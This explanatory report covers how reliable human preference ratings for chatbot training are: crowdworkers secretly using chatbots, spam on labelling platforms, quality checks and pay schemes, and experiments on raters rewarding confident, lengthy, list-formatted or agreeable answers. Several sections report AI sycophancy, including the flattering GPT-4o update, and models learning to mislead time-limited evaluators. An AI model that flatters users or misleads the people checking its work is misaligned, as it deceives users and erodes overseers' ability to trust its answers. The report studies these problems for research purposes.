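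Commercial detectors performed poorly on such texts. GPTZero, for example, recognized only six of ten summaries written by ChatGPT. So the researchers trained their own detector on 320 ChatGPT summaries and on human summaries from an earlier run of the same task, before ChatGPT existed. It was 99% accurate on summaries held back from training. Of the 46 new summaries, it rated 21 (46%) as more likely than not to come from a chatbot, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely. Keystroke records supported the stricter count. Five workers typed their whole summary without pasting anything, and the detector classified all five summaries as human-written.

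With so few summaries, the true share could be from about 20% to 61%. The detector also can't distinguish summaries ChatGPT wrote from those it only polished. Above all, the estimate doesn't carry over to preference rating, where a lazy worker can just guess. The researchers chose summarizing because it is laborious for people and easy for chatbots. TechRadar and other outlets later reported only the upper figure of 46%.

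Two later papers used larger samples or other tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the summarizing task on Prolific, a site popular with academics. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used both sites to run a five-minute opinion survey about drones that paid $1.25.

| Date | Site and task | People | Estimated chatbot use |
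|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk, summary | 44 | 33–46% |
| July 2023 | Prolific, summary | 168 | 33–35% |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific, survey | 50 | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk, survey | 49 | 84% |

The tasks and detection methods differed, so the lower figure for Prolific in 2025 doesn't show that chatbot use fell. The gap between the two sites in 2025 is more convincing because the survey, pay and entry requirements were the same. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something into every open question, or who admitted using AI. They had no confirmed cases to test these rules on. But 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or running several accounts.

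Xu and Malkin's survey included an easy multiple-choice question about a paragraph that participants had just read. Only 67% of the flagged participants in the main conditions got it right, compared with 91% of the others, although all three chatbots the researchers tried answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that the flagged participants let a chatbot write their open answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading. Rating a preference also takes only a click, so careless raters may be more likely to guess than to consult a chatbot, unless they have to explain their choice in writing.

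Some raters may still ask a chatbot which answer is better. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) lists preference labeling among the tasks where this would be particularly harmful. The developer would pay human prices for a judgment it could get far more cheaply from an AI model. The errors would also become systematic, because raters who consult the same chatbot tend to make the same mistakes.

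### Attempts to stop it

Veselovsky and colleagues tested countermeasures on another 720 Prolific workers. Estimated chatbot use was 28% without any countermeasures, and fell to 16% when they directly asked workers not to use chatbots and showed the abstract as an image that couldn't be copied. Of 31 workers who had finished impossibly fast or pasted in stray text from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted using a chatbot. The chatbot summaries were also better in one respect, keeping 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords compared with 31% for the other summaries. A customer who checks only summary quality would therefore reward the workers who used a chatbot.

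Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for a separate group on Mechanical Turk. At least 27% of this group still seemed to have used a chatbot, some apparently by tampering with the survey's code. The ban made chatbots harder to use but didn't give workers a reason to do the task properly, and 29% wrote worthless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

Researchers often miss such answers or aren't sure what to do about them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers through crowdsourcing. Of these, 44 had noticed chatbot-written answers, most often because of the style or how fast the worker had finished. Speed may not be a reliable sign, though. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the flagged participants took a median of ten minutes and the others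 six, a difference that could be due to chance but doesn't suggest that chatbot users are faster. Six of the 44 researchers had left suspected chatbot answers in their data without marking them.

### Why Mechanical Turk closed

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on July 30, 2026, and closed the site on September 30. In its notice, Amazon said only that it regularly evaluates its services and had made the decision "following an assessment". A spokesperson added that Amazon was focused on giving customers the best possible experience.

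Workers and commentators have offered more specific explanations for the shutdown. Krista Pawloski, an organizer with the workers' group Turkopticon, said the site had been in decline for years and that Amazon seemed to be spending less on it. Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* reports her view that workers were moving to newer competitors. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* adds that workers' use of chatbots had made the site's data less valuable, and that AI labs now prefer vendors with vetted experts, such as Scale AI and Surge AI. These explanations are plausible and compatible, but Amazon hasn't confirmed any of them.

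Workers had about five weeks' notice that Mechanical Turk was closing. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that only some of them saw the banner announcing it, and that most of those she encountered learned of it from one another. Kauffman, who once relied on the site as a full-time job, accuses Amazon of abandoning people in more than 200 countries once their work was no longer useful to it.

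### Scale AI's "experts"

Scale AI's experts were not always vetted. In 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported on internal documents from "Bulba Experts", a program in which Scale AI's contractors helped train Google's chatbot, then called Bard. Landymore summarizes the report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. The report appeared shortly after Meta bought 49% of Scale AI.

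Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors working through Scale AI's platforms Remotasks and Outlier flooded the program with gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes", which the documents call spam. A former manager who had reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified that contributors had them. The manager said the department that assigned workers once "dumped 800 spammers" into the team. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid anyway, and that some who were caught came back by disguising their location.

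Scale AI's countermeasures were crude. Memos told staff to reject or remove contributors from entire countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This shut out honest workers in those countries, while spammers could get around it by disguising their location. Supervisors were also advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, which tries to detect chatbot text. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes a former contributor from the same report as saying there was "no authentication at the beginning".

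Scale AI replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". This reply is about what Google received, which the published documents don't show. Scale AI didn't deny that people submitted a great deal of spam. Safeguards would probably have removed most of the gibberish, but incorrect information in good prose is much harder to filter out, especially if the reviewers had no more expertise than the contributors. It's unclear how much of the spam involved preference ratings, because most of the examples are written text.

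Scale AI has since tightened its controls, but workers have complained about these too. In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, they describe repeated, unpaid interviews with an AI to qualify for assignments, and software that could take screenshots of the websites they visited. A source at Scale AI said the software was meant to calculate pay accurately, not to "actively monitor" anyone. Recruiting better-qualified workers also doesn't help if they get no work. casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* cites an investigation by the news outlet Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly qualified "AI tutors" had sat idle for months while people on minimal wages did the tasks.

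### What quality checks catch

Vendors and developers use five main kinds of check, often in combination.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance test | People who misunderstand the guidelines | People who stop trying once hired or had help with the test |
| Control questions | Random clicking | Errors on subjects the questions don't cover; raters who recognize the questions |
| Repeated questions | Random clicking | Any consistent habit, such as always choosing the longer answer |
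| Agreement with other raters | Random clicking, misread instructions | Mistakes that most raters share |
| Review by a second person | Gibberish, ignored instructions | Errors that the reviewer can't see either |

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, required raters to pass an entrance test with 90% accuracy against an answer key. The raters first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm, and then ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer key suits the first step well, because raters can decide most cases from the list.

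Suppose such a test has 20 questions with two options each, and the pass mark is 18. Someone who guesses has a one in 5,000 chance of passing, and someone who is right 80% of the time has a 21% chance. If the second person can try again under two more accounts, their chance of passing at least once rises to 50%. An entrance test is therefore much weaker on a platform that doesn't check identities.

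Control questions keep testing raters during the job. They need answers that nobody can dispute, so they tend to be easy. A rater who gets them all right may still miss a wrong drug dose. A developer could plant wrong doses in some questions, but it would have to pay a doctor or pharmacist to write them, and replace them whenever raters shared the answers. Control questions also don't reliably catch raters who use chatbots, because a chatbot can answer most of them.

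Repeated questions need no answer key. In the coin-tossing model by Liu and colleagues, if η is the share of pairs that a rater treats carefully, the chance of choosing the same answer both times is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for careful people who change their minds, as they may on close calls or questions of values. With δ at 0.1, a rater who is always careful repeats the same choice 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of the pairs does so 86% of the time. With 100 repeated pairs, a difference of nine points is usually large enough to notice.

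Qualified human reviewers are expensive. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that can afford to have experts inspect hundreds of ratings per rater could hire those experts to do the rating instead. The company would still need a way to check the experts' ratings.

### How agreement checks can punish the careful rater

Comparing raters with one another is inexpensive, but it rewards those who choose what the others choose. The invented raters from the first section choose a correct answer over a fluent, wrong one 95% of the time if they can check the facts and 35% if they can't. In a group with one rater who can check and four who can't, the comparison would tend to favor the four who can't.

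The rater who checks agrees with any one of the others on 36.5% of such pairs (0.95 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 0.65). The other four agree with one another on 54.5% and with the group as a whole on 50%, the same rate as someone who tossed a coin. A vendor that dismissed the rater with the lowest agreement would therefore dismiss the only one who knew the answers.

Most pairs are less misleading than this, and knowledge helps on ordinary ones. Suppose the person who checks is right on 95% of ordinary pairs and the others are right on 90%. The checker then agrees with the group on 86% of them, and the others on 83%. Under these assumptions, the checker has a lower overall agreement score than the others once misleading pairs make up more than 18% of the total. That share is plausible in a difficult subject such as medicine. Anthropic saw a milder version of this problem, in which workers who discussed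 difficult subjects got lower agreement scores.

Chatbots add another difficulty because two raters who copy from the same one will agree almost perfectly. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* proposes that the company first ask a chatbot to label the same items, then give workers credit only for agreement that the chatbot's labels don't already predict. Two workers would score well if they both noticed something the chatbot missed, but would get no credit for copying its answers.

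The method works best against people who copy without looking at the task. People who read the task, form an opinion and then submit the chatbot's answer anyway are harder to detect, and according to the paper, catching every such strategy may require many items with verified answers. The method also doesn't help a rater who is the only one to check, because agreement still requires two raters.

### Paying for careful work

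Vendors can also use these checks to set pay. In the contracts that Liu and colleagues analyze, the company sees the result of checking n ratings, such as how many repeated pairs received the same choice twice, but can't observe η. The rater knows how pay depends on that result and chooses how much effort to put in.

They compare a contract that pays a fixed bonus if the rater's score reaches a threshold with one in which pay rises steadily with the score. Suppose 100 of a rater's pairs are repeats, and the company pays a bonus for at least 85 matching choices. A fully careful rater is practically certain to get it, but so is one who tosses a coin on 5% of the pairs, so the bonus gives raters no reason to be fully careful. Raising the threshold to 95 gives them a reason, but then even a fully careful rater misses the bonus about 38% of the time through bad luck. Paying for each matching pair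 avoids the problem, because more care always earns more on average.

The main result is that the company's loss from not being able to observe care directly shrinks as the number of checks, n, grows. The loss is proportional to 1/√(I·n·log n) with a threshold bonus and 1/(I·n) with steadily rising pay, where I is how much a single check reveals about the rater's care. If the company increases its checks from 100 to 400, the loss falls to about 44% of its original size with the bonus and to 25% with rising pay. Liu and colleagues prove that no other contract makes the loss shrink faster. Earlier work found threshold bonuses to be best, but it assumed that workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort, whereas here they can cut back by any small amount.

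The proof covers effort but not knowledge, so a careful rater who always mistakes fluent wrong answers for correct ones still earns full pay. The model also assumes that lazy raters choose at random. When pay depends on consistency, a lazy rater can do better by always choosing the longer answer, which takes a second and produces a perfect score. Such a payment scheme could then replace random errors with systematic ones. To prevent this, a company would have to add control questions in which the longer answer is wrong.

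### Ratings from ordinary users

Developers can also collect preferences without paying anyone. ChatGPT occasionally shows users two answers to their question and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, since hired raters may not know the subject. This is true of a programmer who can run the suggested code, but less true of someone who asks about a drug because they don't know the answer. Even that person, though, knows better than a stranger what they wanted to find out.

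Users don't have to read both answers, and most of the checks described above don't work on them. A company can't insert control questions into someone's private conversation or ask them to judge the same pair twice.

Users' standards also change over time. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* describes a study by Chen, Zhu and Zheng of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes in which users judged both answers bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month for the same pairs of unchanged models. Complaints from different months therefore aren't quite comparable. Choices between two answers should be less affected, since a user's higher standards apply to both.

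Cai and Li propose estimating how attentive each user is by taking the two answers from different models, one known to be better than the other. Attentive users should prefer the better model more often, while users who click at random will choose each about half the time. The chance that a user chooses the better model is

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer that model. If μ is 0.7 and someone chooses the better model 60% of the time, their attentiveness is 0.5. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then uses this and each person's record to decide whose ratings to keep. Cai and Li report that a chatbot trained on the filtered ratings performed better.

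The method needs a long record for each user. Someone who clicks at random has about a 17% chance of choosing the better model at least seven times in ten comparisons, but will almost never choose it at least 70 times in 100. The company also has to know μ, because a fully attentive user with μ at 0.6 and a mostly careless one with μ at 1 would both choose the better model 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs. With 50 pairs, however, an estimate of 0.7 could easily be off by ten points, which would make every user look much more or less attentive than they are.

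The main version of the method also assumes that μ is the same for all users. A tax lawyer who read every answer closely might find the two models equally good on tax law, even though one is better in general, and so choose each half the time. The lawyer's record would look the same as that of someone who clicked at random, and the algorithm would discard the lawyer's ratings. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking the subject of their questions into account, which would help if the company had enough ratings from tax lawyers to estimate μ for them.

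## Experiments on what raters reward when they cannot check the facts

Quality checks can catch raters who click at random, but careful raters also choose wrong answers when they can't tell which one is right. Several teams have studied whether a confident tone, agreement with the user, length or neat formatting sways raters in those cases. A chatbot changes as a result only if raters favor one of these features, the reward model learns to favor it too, and training then makes the chatbot show more of it. Most studies cover only one or two of these steps.

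### Confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. The researchers used Prolific to recruit native English speakers with perfect approval records, who judged how-to guides, news summaries and product descriptions, most of them written by language models. One group of raters gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked which kinds of error each text contained, such as false statements, repetition or refusing a reasonable request.

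In the first experiment, with 900 texts, the researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. False statements and misrepresentations of the user's request had much less effect, so a reward model trained on such scores would penalize a refusal more heavily than a false statement.

The second experiment varied the style. Hidden instructions told the models to answer cautiously, assertively, in simple words as if to a child, or in complex technical language. The researchers also looked for errors themselves in a sample of 300 answers. These are the shares of answers in which each side found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

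| Style | Raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters found errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did in ordinary answers, more than half as often in cautious ones and less than a tenth as often in assertive ones (2.2% against 24.6%). Complexity made little difference to the raters. The researchers knew what they were testing. They also checked only about 50 to 60 answers per style, so the higher error rate they found in assertive answers than in cautious ones could be due to chance. But the gap between raters and researchers on assertive answers is too large to put down to the small sample.

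The instructions asked these raters to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. However, they earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took them less than 2 minutes and 50 seconds. In that time they had to read both answers and look for seven kinds of error.

Hosking and colleagues also combined four raters' marks by majority, with ties counting as half, so an error that only one rater noticed was not counted. If raters noticed errors independently and never raised false alarms, the figures in the table would mean each rater noticed about 30% of the errors in ordinary answers and a little under 20% in assertive ones.

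Assertive answers also got slightly higher overall scores, and cautious ones got the lowest. The researchers had less evidence about the effect on training. Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score, but the models differed in many other ways. The study suggests that having raters look for specific errors first may be an inexpensive partial remedy, because raters who had just done so gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely.

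### Agreeing with the user's mistake

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy at all three steps. They first confirmed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when a user questioned its answers.

The researchers then took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of winning if the others stayed the same. It correctly predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of pairs it hadn't seen, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same ratings.

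No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped. In HH-RLHF, the raters were also the users, so answers that matched their beliefs may simply have looked correct to them.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and imagined a user stating each one and asking for a comment. For each misconception, five raters chose between a paragraph that corrected the mistake and one that agreed with it. The researchers told them not to look anything up. A language model had written the agreeing paragraphs under instructions to deceive subtly. It made 4,096 attempts per misconception, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

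The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest level includes the claims that vaccines are dangerous and that sound can travel through a vacuum. The hardest includes the claims that the sun looks yellow from space and that multiplying two irrational numbers always gives an irrational number. Raters usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

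The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false paragraph higher 45% of the time. When the alternative was only a brief objection such as "I don't think that's right", it scored the false paragraph higher 95% of the time across the whole set of misconceptions. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to explain its corrections, but also to agree rather than object without giving a reason.

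The difficulty levels are rough. Claude 2 gave 84% of the misconceptions less than a 5% chance of being true, so much of the ranking depends on small differences in its confidence. Some of the hardest misconceptions are debatable, such as the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, so some of the raters' apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements. The researchers call the collection a proof of concept and recommend a larger one with more thorough fact-checking.

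The researchers drew up to 32 answers from an older model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. The chosen answers were less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But Claude 2 repeated such mistakes more often as its reinforcement learning went on, and its feedback on arguments came to depend more on whether the user liked them.

Shapira and colleagues consider such evidence mostly observational because it often doesn't separate the reward model's influence from the training algorithm's. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators with limited time accepted wrong answers more often after the models went through preference training.

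### Length and formatting

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traces the effect of length from raters to chatbot. The study used about 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, collected for OpenAI's WebGPT project. Raters preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time. In a reward model trained on these comparisons, scores for answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length, where 1 would mean that they rose exactly in step. Reinforcement learning then increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

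The researchers also compared answers of similar length from before and after this training. Only 2% of the increase in reward scores remained, so nearly all of the increase came from longer answers.

A win rate of 55.7% gives a learned lead of 0.23. In the simplified model of training from the first section, with β at 10, a chatbot that at first gave a long and a short answer equally often would give the long one 91% of the time after training. The actual reward model also exaggerated the raters' preference. Its predictions were close to even for most comparisons, and its confident predictions, right or wrong, usually favored the longer answer. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) describes a similarly strong link between length and score in a reward model trained on HH-RLHF.

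Raters may have had good reasons to prefer longer answers, which often contain more information. To test the effect of length alone, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. The resulting answers beat the original chatbot's 56% of the time, compared with 58% with the real reward model. But AI judges made these comparisons, and they may also favor longer answers.

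In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared winning and losing answers in about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. The winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. The winners also more often contained bold text, lists and exclamation marks. These voters showed no preference for links, unlike Anthropic's crowdworkers, who often preferred answers with broken links.

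Votes like these can't show that the formatting caused the wins, since better models may also use more of it. Zhang and colleagues therefore deliberately biased a set of 71,600 existing comparisons by adding about 500 in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. In a test on matched pairs, the reward model's preference for the list rose from 51% to 77.5%. Adding the same number of comparisons that favored bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

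Chatbots trained with the biased reward models used more lists and bold text than before. This is strong evidence that a small amount of biased data can change a chatbot's style, though real ratings are less one-sided than those planted in the experiment.

### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Later studies suggest that superficial features of an answer affect reward models' scores more than raters' judgments. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same. Three people judged each pair. For every feature except vagueness, they were Prolific workers in the US and UK who had passed a test for AI tasks. They earned $15 an hour, had about four minutes per pair and had to explain each choice in writing.

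On average, the added features made an answer slightly less likely to win with the raters (a correlation of −0.12) but more likely to win with a reward model (0.36). Raters chose the flattering answer only about half the time. Lists were an exception, helping an answer about as much with raters as with reward models.

Reward models may have learned these preferences from ratings of ordinary answers. In a sample of their training data, a structured answer beat an unstructured one 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. If the winning answers were also better in other ways, the reward models could have learned to favor the formatting or jargon itself. AI models made some of these choices, so the percentages don't measure human preferences alone. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't add factual errors to the answers, so their results don't show whether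 raters would notice a false claim in a confident answer.

The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) questions how much human ratings encourage sycophancy. The researchers point out that agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. They had an AI model judge whether users' claims were valid and how strongly each answer supported them. The model's verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched people's about 92% of the time.

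In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a newer dataset with raters from five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

Raters often had good reason to prefer agreement. For valid factual claims in HH-RLHF, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 14.5 points. For invalid claims about morals and relationships, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while raters in Community Alignment preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. In Chatbot Arena, however, the gap for these invalid claims was 23.4 points in favor of the more agreeable answer. Voters there were judging answers to their own messages, so they may have enjoyed hearing that they were right.

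Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the effect of flattery depends on who the raters are and what they are asked to do, and that raters have no general taste for it. But they warn that a reward model could learn to favor agreement in general, even when raters mostly have good reason to reward it.

The evidence for the three steps varies by feature:

| Feature | Raters favor it | Reward model favors it | Chatbot shows more of it after training |
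|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | Yes (Hosking and colleagues) | Not tested | Preliminary evidence (Hosking and colleagues) |
| Agreement with the user | Sometimes (Sharma and colleagues); weakly overall (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | Sometimes, mainly on hard misconceptions (Sharma and colleagues) | Mixed (Sharma and colleagues) |
| Length | Slightly (Singhal and colleagues) | Strongly (Singhal and colleagues) | Yes (Singhal and colleagues) |
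| Lists | Yes (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Yes (Bharadwaj and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues) | Yes, with planted ratings (Zhang and colleagues) |

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The opinions of ordinary users appear to have contributed to the same problem in April 2025. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

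OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early explanation. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the votes probably amplified the shift. It hasn't published a test of the votes alone, so how much they contributed is unknown.

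If OpenAI is right, its usual training discouraged sycophancy until users' votes weakened that effect. A user giving a thumbs-up is less able to notice sycophancy than Sharma and colleagues' raters were, because the user sees only one answer and may hold the mistaken belief it endorses. The raters were judging a stranger's belief and could compare the answer with a correction.

OpenAI also relied partly on users' approval when it checked the update before release. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations generally looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Testing the update on more users might only have confirmed that they liked it.

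To reduce the harm quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with each conversation) before restoring the old version. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised changes to its training methods. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

### Habits learned before preference training

Some researchers think raters get too much of the blame. A language model first learns to predict text (pretraining), and usually then learns to imitate example answers. Either stage could teach it to agree with people.

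Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They measured sycophancy by how often each copy agreed with a user's opinions, flattered a user who wanted advice, or gave up a correct answer when a user objected. After the models had learned from example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

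Yang and colleagues conclude that human preferences may be less responsible than developers' choice of training data. But stronger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so raters may have influenced those answers indirectly, as the researchers acknowledge. AI models also supplied preference labels for these systems, including GPT-4o for Tülu 3, so the study provides little evidence of how hired raters would have affected them.

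Different kinds of sycophancy may also come from different stages of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models. They sometimes put a claim before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and sometimes objected after the model answered.

The researchers measured both how firmly a model held its answer and how far a claim moved it away from that answer. Counting only changed answers can make a model look less suggestible than it is, because a model that starts out nearly certain may keep its answer even if the claim moves it a long way.

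Claims in the prompt influenced every pretrained model, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable person's. According to earlier work cited in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), OLMo 2 began to follow suggested answers within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. Pretrained models mostly did not give up an answer merely because the user objected, but every version that had received further training did. Yao and colleagues attribute this habit to post-training, which includes training on example answers as well as preference training, so it can't be blamed on raters alone.

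The instructions given to a judge can also make a model more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose grading criteria emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model wrongly agreed with users about three percentage points more often than a version whose criteria played those values down. Across 14 finished models, adding a user profile before the question increased wrong agreement by about seven percentage points. Neither experiment used human raters, but developers' instructions can influence them too, as OpenAI suspected when InstructGPT hedged about the cannonball and the pumpkin.

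Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and thought the earlier stages of training had probably contributed. But they argue that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out, and this didn't happen. Even if raters don't cause sycophancy, a reward model can remove it only if raters consistently prefer answers that correct the user, which is harder when they can't tell that the user is wrong.

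## PRISM and other tests of whose values ratings carry

Some prompts have no right answer. If someone asks a chatbot whether abortion is wrong, or how to cope with a death in the family, two careful raters may choose different answers because they hold different values. The reward model then learns from the preferences of whichever raters the company hired. The effect on the finished chatbot is hard to measure, because pretraining and the company's guidelines also shape its answers.

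### How the favored model changes with the group

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. The UK and US samples matched their national populations by age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 separate national studies so that participants wouldn't come mostly from countries with many Prolific workers. White, Western and educated people were still overrepresented.

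Participants first answered questions about their background, described their values in a few sentences and wrote instructions for an ideal chatbot. They also rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Nearly everyone wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, and these qualities averaged 86 to 89. Participants disagreed much more about whether a chatbot needs to match their values, which had an average rating of 54.

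Each participant then held six conversations on subjects they chose. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to them, and two were about something controversial in their community. Up to four models, drawn from a set of 21, answered the opening message. The participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the score as a number from 1 to 100, under the same pseudonymous ID as the participant's survey answers. Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what made an answer good.

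The models' rankings depended on who rated them and on the subject of the conversation. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants, a small Llama model was seven places lower among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher among those in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

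Some of these shifts may be due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the ranking of the top ten models varied a great deal between draws, so a move of seven places in one region isn't clear evidence of a cultural difference. People can also prefer a model for reasons other than its values. For example, participants scored refusals to engage lower and longer answers slightly higher.

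Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small panel chooses one model for everybody. Panels of ten people were more likely than panels of 100 to choose a model that the population liked less. All-male panels tended to choose models that suited other people less well. Panels of 100 white Americans did slightly better for the US population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but worse for Americans who weren't white.

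No model was the first choice of most participants. In the US sample, the most popular model had about a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among four models, compared with 25% if people had chosen at random.

### When every answer on offer is similar

PRISM shows that people want different things from a chatbot, but Kirk and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on each group's ratings. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, found that this is hard to do because raters can only choose among the answers they see, which tend to express the same values.

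The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One was a standard answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers had selected two others to express opposite values and a third to express a balance between them.

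Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. Scores on the first dimension ranged from 0, for participants who always chose the traditional answer, to 1, for those who always chose the secular one.

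In every country, people's scores were spread widely around the middle. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, all the models gave mostly secular and self-expressive answers. Only 41% of people's scores were at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions.

The 41% probably overstates the mismatch. Each person's score on a dimension rests on only about seven choices, assuming the prompts were divided evenly between the two dimensions. Someone who picked among the three selected answers at random would usually score between 0.2 and 0.8, so part of the spread may be noise. The main analysis also leaves out every case in which a participant preferred the standard Llama answer. The evidence that the models' answers are uniform is clearer. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, the set included a traditional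 answer only 15% of the time on average, and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time.

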